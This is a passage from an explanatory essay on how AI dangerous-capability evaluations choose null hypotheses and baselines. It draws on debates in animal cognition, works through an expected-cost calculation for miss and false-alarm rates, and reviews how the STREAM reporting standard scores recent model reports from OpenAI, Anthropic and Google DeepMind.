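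### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

The ordinary test assumes there is no effect unless the data show otherwise, while the rule-out test starts by assuming the model is dangerous. Statistics can't settle which assumption to start from. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the standard theory of testing one hypothesis against another, compared the problem in 1933 to a court deciding how many votes it should take to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and the danger to the community. Mathematics can only show how to control the risk of each error.

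Bausman and Halina explain why favouring "no effect" is usually reasonable in an experiment. The null hypothesis there represents variation from sources such as participants' age and education. Researchers have spread this variation randomly across the arms and can measure it within each arm. Keeping the null hypothesis means only that this variation could have produced the result.

They object when scientists give the same privilege to an ordinary theory because it is simpler, and they call such a theory a "pseudo-null". One of their examples is Hubbell's neutral theory of ecology. Hubbell argued that once the theory fits the data acceptably, the burden of proof moves to anyone who thinks a more complex theory is needed. But Purves and Pacala built a model in which differences between species matter a great deal, and it produces exactly the same patterns. A good fit therefore can't favour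 the neutral theory over that model.

The other example concerns chimpanzees, which prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. Most researchers conclude that chimpanzees keep track of what others see. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues think chimpanzees may only follow rules about behaviour, such as expecting an animal to defend food in its direct line of sight. They call this the null hypothesis and want researchers to reject it before crediting chimpanzees with anything more. Bausman and Halina reply that nobody has measured these rules the way an experimenter measures random variation, and that supporters tend to propose a new rule after each result. They argue only that both theories should compete with their rivals on equal terms, not that either is false.

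Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that animal research systematically underestimates animals' minds. She keeps the null hypothesis but proposes that it should be the hypothesis with the best evidence, not the simplest one. An earlier draft by Mikhalevich (2014) points out that philosophers had concentrated on the strict limit for false positives and neglected the choice of null. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, contrasts her proposal with "evidentialism", which has no default.

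Choosing the hypothesis with the best evidence has a weakness, because past choices shape the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes an argument that simple associative learning should be the default because it is widespread among animals. But if researchers choose it whenever two explanations fit equally well, it will look more widespread than it is. Similarly, evaluators who always attribute a model's success to memorised answers will accumulate apparent evidence that models mostly memorise.

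*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful form of associative learning can explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning, so researchers should study errors, biases and limits instead of trying to reject that explanation first. An AI evaluator could apply this by changing a quantity in a published problem so that the correct answer changes. A model that gives the old answer is probably recalling it, whereas one that works out the new answer isn't relying only on memory of the original.

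"This model adds nothing to a web search" is a proper null hypothesis in a randomised trial, because the control arm shows what people achieve with a web search. Without such a trial, it is a pseudo-null, a claim about the model that needs evidence like any other. "Dangerous until shown to be safe" has no special statistical status either, and evaluators who assume it have to justify it by the consequences of being wrong.

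SecureBio makes that case for biological risk, where it considers a miss much worse than a false alarm. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued similarly about animal welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would treat an order of animals as sentient if at least one of its species shows one credible indicator of sentience. Michael Woodruff finds this standard too weak, while Rachael Brown finds it too strong for cases with several weak signs that point the same way. Researchers in that field generally agree that the consequences of error should affect the standard of evidence, but they don't agree on where to set it.

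A standard low enough to catch every dangerous system will also delay many harmless ones. In the invented example, the chance level flagged 22 of 40. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders are more willing to accept needless audits, while others are more willing to accept too little scrutiny of some dangerous systems. For pandemic-scale harm, the argument for precaution is stronger, but it doesn't justify every possible safeguard at the first sign of danger.

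### How costs change the choice of baseline

A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit. Let q be the share of new models that have the dangerous ability, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The average cost per model is then:

expected cost = q × m × cost of a miss + (1 − q) × f × cost of a false alarm

The table applies this to the 80 test models, assuming that one new model in ten has the ability and that a false alarm costs 1 unit. The last column is the cost of skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model.

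| Cost of a miss | Chance level | Options-only score | Specialists' average | Safeguard every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | **0.07** | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | **0.17** | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 100 | **0.50** | 1.07 | 6.50 | 0.90 |

Bold marks the choice whose errors do the least harm. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the specialists' average is slightly better than the options-only score. The options-only score is best when a miss is between about 1.2 and 43 times as bad as a false alarm, and above that the chance level is best. Someone who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 30 times as bad can therefore agree to use the options-only score.

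At a ratio of 100, using the options-only score costs more than safeguarding every model without a test. The chance level looks better only because it missed none of the 40 capable models. If its true miss rate were 7%, its cost would be about 1.2, and safeguarding every model would cost less.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response to it. A few more days of testing is a small burden, so a low baseline is suitable for triggering it. Withholding a model is a much larger burden and requires stronger evidence, unless the model could do so much harm that even a small probability of it is unacceptable. The developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to set the baseline too high. Publishing both error rates would let a regulator repeat the calculation with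 the public's losses.

### What developers disclose about baselines

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria, five of them about baselines. A developer that uses a human baseline should report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them
- their scores, with margins of error, and any differences between their test and the model's
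- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model (if the developer's own is not at the frontier) or danger levels set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, the same problem as with moving baselines. The model report itself has to include all of this information, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. Under a separate criterion, the developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance.

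None of STREAM's five baseline criteria requires a chance level or an options-only score, so a report on a multiple-choice test could meet all five without giving either. STREAM rates how fully developers report their tests rather than how good the tests are, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor baseline. STREAM's first version doesn't cover trials with people.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report gave concrete conditions that would have changed its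 conclusion about the model's capabilities.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original comparison had shown that the model was improving, but not that it was already at about expert level. However, the added virology comparison favors Gemini, because the expert score came from the harder select-all version of the test, while Gemini took the single-answer version.

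The three reports predate STREAM, so the scores describe existing habits rather than compliance with it. The scores also involve some judgement, and three reports are too few to represent the industry. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives overlapping advice. It recommends reporting participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system.

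More recent evidence concerns companies' safety frameworks rather than their model reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Without a numerical threshold, a company can't calculate in advance how large a trial it needs to rule out a dangerous difference.
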